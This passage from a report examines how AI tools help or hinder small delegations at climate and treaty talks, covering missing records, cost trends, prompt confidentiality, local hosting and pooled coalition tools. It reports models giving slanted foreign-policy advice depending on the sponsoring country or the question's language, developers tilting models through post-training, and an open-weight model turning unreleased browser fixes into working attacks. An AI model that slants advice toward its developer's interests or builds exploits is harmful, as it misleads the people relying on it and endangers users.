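Much of what happens at a summit leaves no public record. *What I Saw From Inside COP31* (Sefa-Nyarko, 2026) describes hundreds of conversations and alliances that formed around the failed deal in Antalya. According to Fiji's chief negotiator, some countries supported Pacific priorities only in closed rooms. An AI tool that had only the public statements would have listed those countries as opponents, and a delegation that trusted the tool might not have approached them.

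Pérez-Hernández imagines a diplomat leaving one meeting to find an AI summary of another held at the same time. The AI would need a recording, a transcript or somebody's notes to produce it. Foloppe's interviewees said AI could report on meetings they had missed, but only from public records or documents that someone gives it. The UN has cut back its broadcasts and written records of meetings because of its financial crisis, and the diplomats wanted them restored. These cuts now do more harm than they used to because they also deprive small missions of material for their AI tools. Large delegations lose less because they have their own note-takers in the room.

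AI tools also don't solve the problem of attendance. A researcher who has studied the climate talks for several years told Grist that those with the most capacity set the pace and define the terms. Software could at least help a small delegation identify which of the evening's overlapping sessions matters most to it, which would be better than guessing.

### How one could measure results

Foloppe noted in 2025 a lack of data on AI's concrete effects in multilateral negotiations, and organisers' reports don't fill the gap. One reason is that NegotiateCOP doesn't register its users or store their questions, which protects delegations but prevents its builders from linking use to results. The plastics treaty and the Antalya pact also failed, which left fewer outcomes to study.

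A fair test would also have to be large. Suppose 20% of small delegations' proposed wording normally survives into the final text, and an AI advisor raises this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,100 proposals from delegations with the advisor and another 1,100 from delegations without it. If 30 small delegations each made five proposals per summit, collecting that many would take about fifteen summits. In practice it would take longer, because proposals from the same delegation tend to succeed or fail together.

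Researchers could measure earlier steps much sooner. They can't withhold a free website from half of the delegations, but they could offer training and daily support, like Polly's office hours, to a random half of applicants. They could then compare how often the two groups speak, how many proposals they submit and how many other countries co-sponsor them. Members of the same coalition share what they learn, so the comparison would probably understate the benefit.

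The easiest test of NegotiateCOP, which anyone could run without a summit, is to ask it what parties wanted at COP30, compare its answers with Carbon Brief's table of those positions, and check any disagreements against the original documents. This wouldn't show whether the tool helps delegations win concessions, but it would show a delegation of two how often the tool gets other countries' positions wrong.

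## Access to good models, confidentiality and bias

A delegation of three can now afford almost the same AI models as a large foreign ministry. But the ministry has private information to give a model, secure computers to run it on and staff to check its answers. A small delegation that relies on a foreign company's chatbot may expose its fallback position, and the advice it gets can depend on the language it writes in or on which country backs a proposal.

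### Cheap models and the gap at the top

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. The summary tracks the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Such tests are an imperfect guide to real costs. Earlier estimates also vary widely, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Even a 3-fold annual fall would soon make using AI to read documents affordable for almost any delegation.

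The best closed models are still ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in early 2026.

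Open models may lag further behind on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on those with unpublished questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer lag is probably a better estimate of how far behind open models are at giving treaty advice.

Falling prices don't close this gap, because they apply to a fixed level of performance while the best models keep improving. Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance is reached, by 66% in a quarter, compared with 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. Rich delegations can pay that premium, and others get the same capability some months later.

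For reading documents, a model's price matters more than the gap in quality between the two sides' models. Once both sides' software can tell which submissions support a paragraph, a better model adds little. The gap matters when one side's model works against the other's. If a small state uses its model to remove hints of urgency from a minister's speech, a stronger model on the other side may still find some that the first one missed. The speech also stays public, so next year's models can search it again.

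### What a rich state adds to the same model

Two governments can get very different advice from the same model if one gives it better information. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency gathered intelligence on other countries' plans for the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. Few small states can do anything similar. In the fishing example, the small state did worse when the other side had an accurate estimate of the lowest price it would accept. Secret intelligence could supply such an estimate, and giving the small state a better model would not make up for the loss.

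Private records of past talks are a less dramatic but probably more common source of advantage. A ministry with notes on 30 years of consultations can have an AI model search them for "red lines" that a country later gave up. A government without such notes can search only the public record, which mostly contains the red lines and not the concessions that followed.

Richer states can also afford more simulations. Suppose a ministry wants to test 100 versions of a text on each of 100 agenda items against simulated delegations from 190 countries. The 1.9 million questions would cost $570,000 on the newest model, at 30 cents each, and $760 on an older one, at $0.0004 each. Realistic answers would be longer and cost more than answers on a science test, but a rich state could still run simulations on the newest model that a poor state could afford only on an older one. Extra runs average out random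 errors, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about what Brazil wants.

Delegations also need someone to check what a model produces. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its capability index, on its own staff's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A ministry can have a trade lawyer review a model's draft before anyone uses it, while a delegation of three may have to send the draft unchecked or not use it.

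### What a prompt gives away

Suppose the island state in the earlier example officially wants its money within three months and one report every two years. A delegate tells a foreign company's chatbot that the minister would accept yearly reports and a six-month wait, and asks for compromise wording. The prompt shows the island's fallback position, its priorities, and that the minister has already agreed to give way. A donor that obtained the prompt could claim most of the island's information rent. Leaving out the country's name helps little if the attached draft clearly identifies the country.

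Text entered into a company's chatbot travels to the company's servers, where the company may store it and staff may be able to read it. Governments can use legal powers to seek it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if the server is abroad. Since 2008, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies collect foreigners' communications through American companies, including to gather information about foreign affairs. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a mission's documents inviolable wherever they are, but it is unclear whether this covers a chat log on a company's server.

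Deleting a conversation with an AI advisor may not keep it confidential. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data, so such a contract offers some protection.

There seems to be no publicly known case of a government using a delegation's prompts against it, though a successful operation would probably stay secret. Delegates can reduce the risk for free by asking the model for five versions of a paragraph, from the strictest to the loosest, and deciding offline which ones they could accept. Anyone who reads the log would learn the topic but not the delegation's limit. However, the model can't tailor its advice to a limit it hasn't been given.

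### What local hosting costs and protects

A government can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The cheapest way is to use a personal computer with a good graphics card. The best models that can run on such a computer are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. These models are good enough for summaries and probably for most drafting.

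The leading open-weight models need far more memory. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take at least six data-centre chips with 190 gigabytes of memory apiece. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the hardware would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, not including staff to maintain it.

Local hosting keeps prompts away from the provider and from any court with power over the provider. It doesn't protect against a stolen laptop or an intercepted email to the capital, and a poorly maintained server may be less safe than a large company's. In October 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A ministry that installs updates late would be an easy target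 for such attacks.

### Bias in foreign-policy advice

Confidential advice can still be slanted. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built a test for this with the company Scale AI, described in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote 400 scenarios, and the researchers swapped the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia.

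The scenarios about cooperation are more relevant to treaty talks. One is about whether to join a trade agreement that labour organisations oppose. Every model recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time. These scenarios have no correct answer to compare the recommendations with, but a habit of recommending agreement could hurt a country that would be better off with no deal than with the one on offer. Fiji, for example, judged the Antalya pact to be worse than no deal.

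Model size also mattered. In scenarios with three options, the smaller version of Llama 3.1 chose force at a 26% higher rate than the larger one. A delegation that hosts a small model to save money can't assume it gives the same advice as a larger version from the same developer.

Jensen and colleagues tested only in English and mostly used powerful countries, so their results are weak evidence about advice to small states. The conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), adds DeepSeek V3 but otherwise covers the same models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern persists in current ones.

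In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four newer models to rate two proposals, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Only the name of the foreign power supporting each proposal changed. The table shows the average approval score out of 100.

| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
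| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat, asked to give reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Each score averages only about 20 answers, and a country's backing can be a legitimate reason to trust or distrust a shared computer system. But a delegate who asks an AI advisor whether a text is good may get an opinion of the country sponsoring it instead, which could lead a small state to drop a useful proposal. The state can check for this by asking twice, once with the countries' names removed.

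A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash evaluate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (pro-Russian), the average score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, which is spoken in the Central African Republic. The Sango result may partly reflect the models' poor grasp of the language, since confused answers would pull the score towards zero. Either way, two members of a coalition could ask the same question in their own languages and get noticeably different assessments.

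A model may also refuse to help. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 24% of requests to take power from another party, and 41% when that party was a whole society. Swapping the American and Chinese sides in the requests changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Individual models refused much more often in some languages than in others, but these differences largely cancelled out across models. *PowerBench* tested the models with their reasoning turned off. Ordinary requests to summarise or draft a text are presumably refused much less often.

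### One model advising many parties

Colleagues in different delegations often catch each other's mistakes, but this works less well if they all use the same model. Suppose 40 members of a coalition each ask an AI advisor whether a new paragraph would weaken an earlier promise, and the advisor is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, about two members get the wrong answer and the other 38 can correct them. If they all use the same model and it gives them all the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all 40 are wrong.

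Consulting a second model only partly protects against bias. In Chupilkin's language study, the three companies' models ranked countries in a similar order, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.76. A delegation that compares two models' advice may therefore find that it agrees because both models share the same slant.

Parties that use the same model may also suggest similar compromises. This could speed up agreement on wording, but it makes a small state predictable. A counterparty can give the model the small state's public documents, ask what the state should do next, and prepare a reply. The small state can do the same, but it has fewer people to act on the answer.

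Use of AI models is already concentrated in some markets. On OpenRouter, where developers buy access to many models, 40% of requests to the 24 models that Martorell and colleagues studied went to GPT-5.6 Luna. Diplomats may choose differently, but if most of them settled on one provider, that company could affect many delegations at once by changing its model, and it could withdraw the service in the middle of a summit.

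A provider can also influence advice through training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small open-weight models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. They compared the models' answers before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a model answers. In six of the models, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from nearly neutral on China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1.

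Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly pro-China, and seven models are too few to establish a general rule. Martorell and colleagues also found that biases in refusals did not follow the developer's country. Still, Bladon and Bent's result suggests that a provider can change a model's leanings without rebuilding it, and a delegation that sees one answer at a time would be unlikely to notice.

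### Open weights, regional hosting and pooled tools

Open weights give a government control over its model, because nobody else can alter or withdraw a copy it has downloaded. But they don't remove bias, and they are hard to inspect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full description of its training data. A Swiss public consortium did release its model's data and training code along with the weights. Future supply is also uncertain, since Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights in 2026 before deciding against it.

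Governments that can't run a server could rent one in their region. This puts their prompts under a neighbour's laws instead of a great power's, but the neighbour may be taking part in the same negotiations. A Pacific island state that used an Australian data centre for COP31 would have stored its fallback positions in the country that was leading the negotiations.

Pooling is probably the most promising response because it addresses more than the price of the model. If hardware costs $300,000, each member of a coalition of 40 would pay $7,500. The members could share a security specialist and a few experts to check the advisor's output. They could also combine their notes from past talks to build something closer to a large ministry's archive. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends routine testing of models before governments use them. A coalition could run these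 tests once for all its members, in their own languages and with the countries' names swapped to check for bias.

Members would still have to decide what to keep from one another. A state that tells the shared advisor which offer would tempt it to leave the coalition also tells whoever runs the server. The members could therefore pool their archives but keep their own limits in separate accounts that the administrators can't read. The advisor would then be less able to find a deal that holds the coalition together, because it would not have information about what each member needs to stay.
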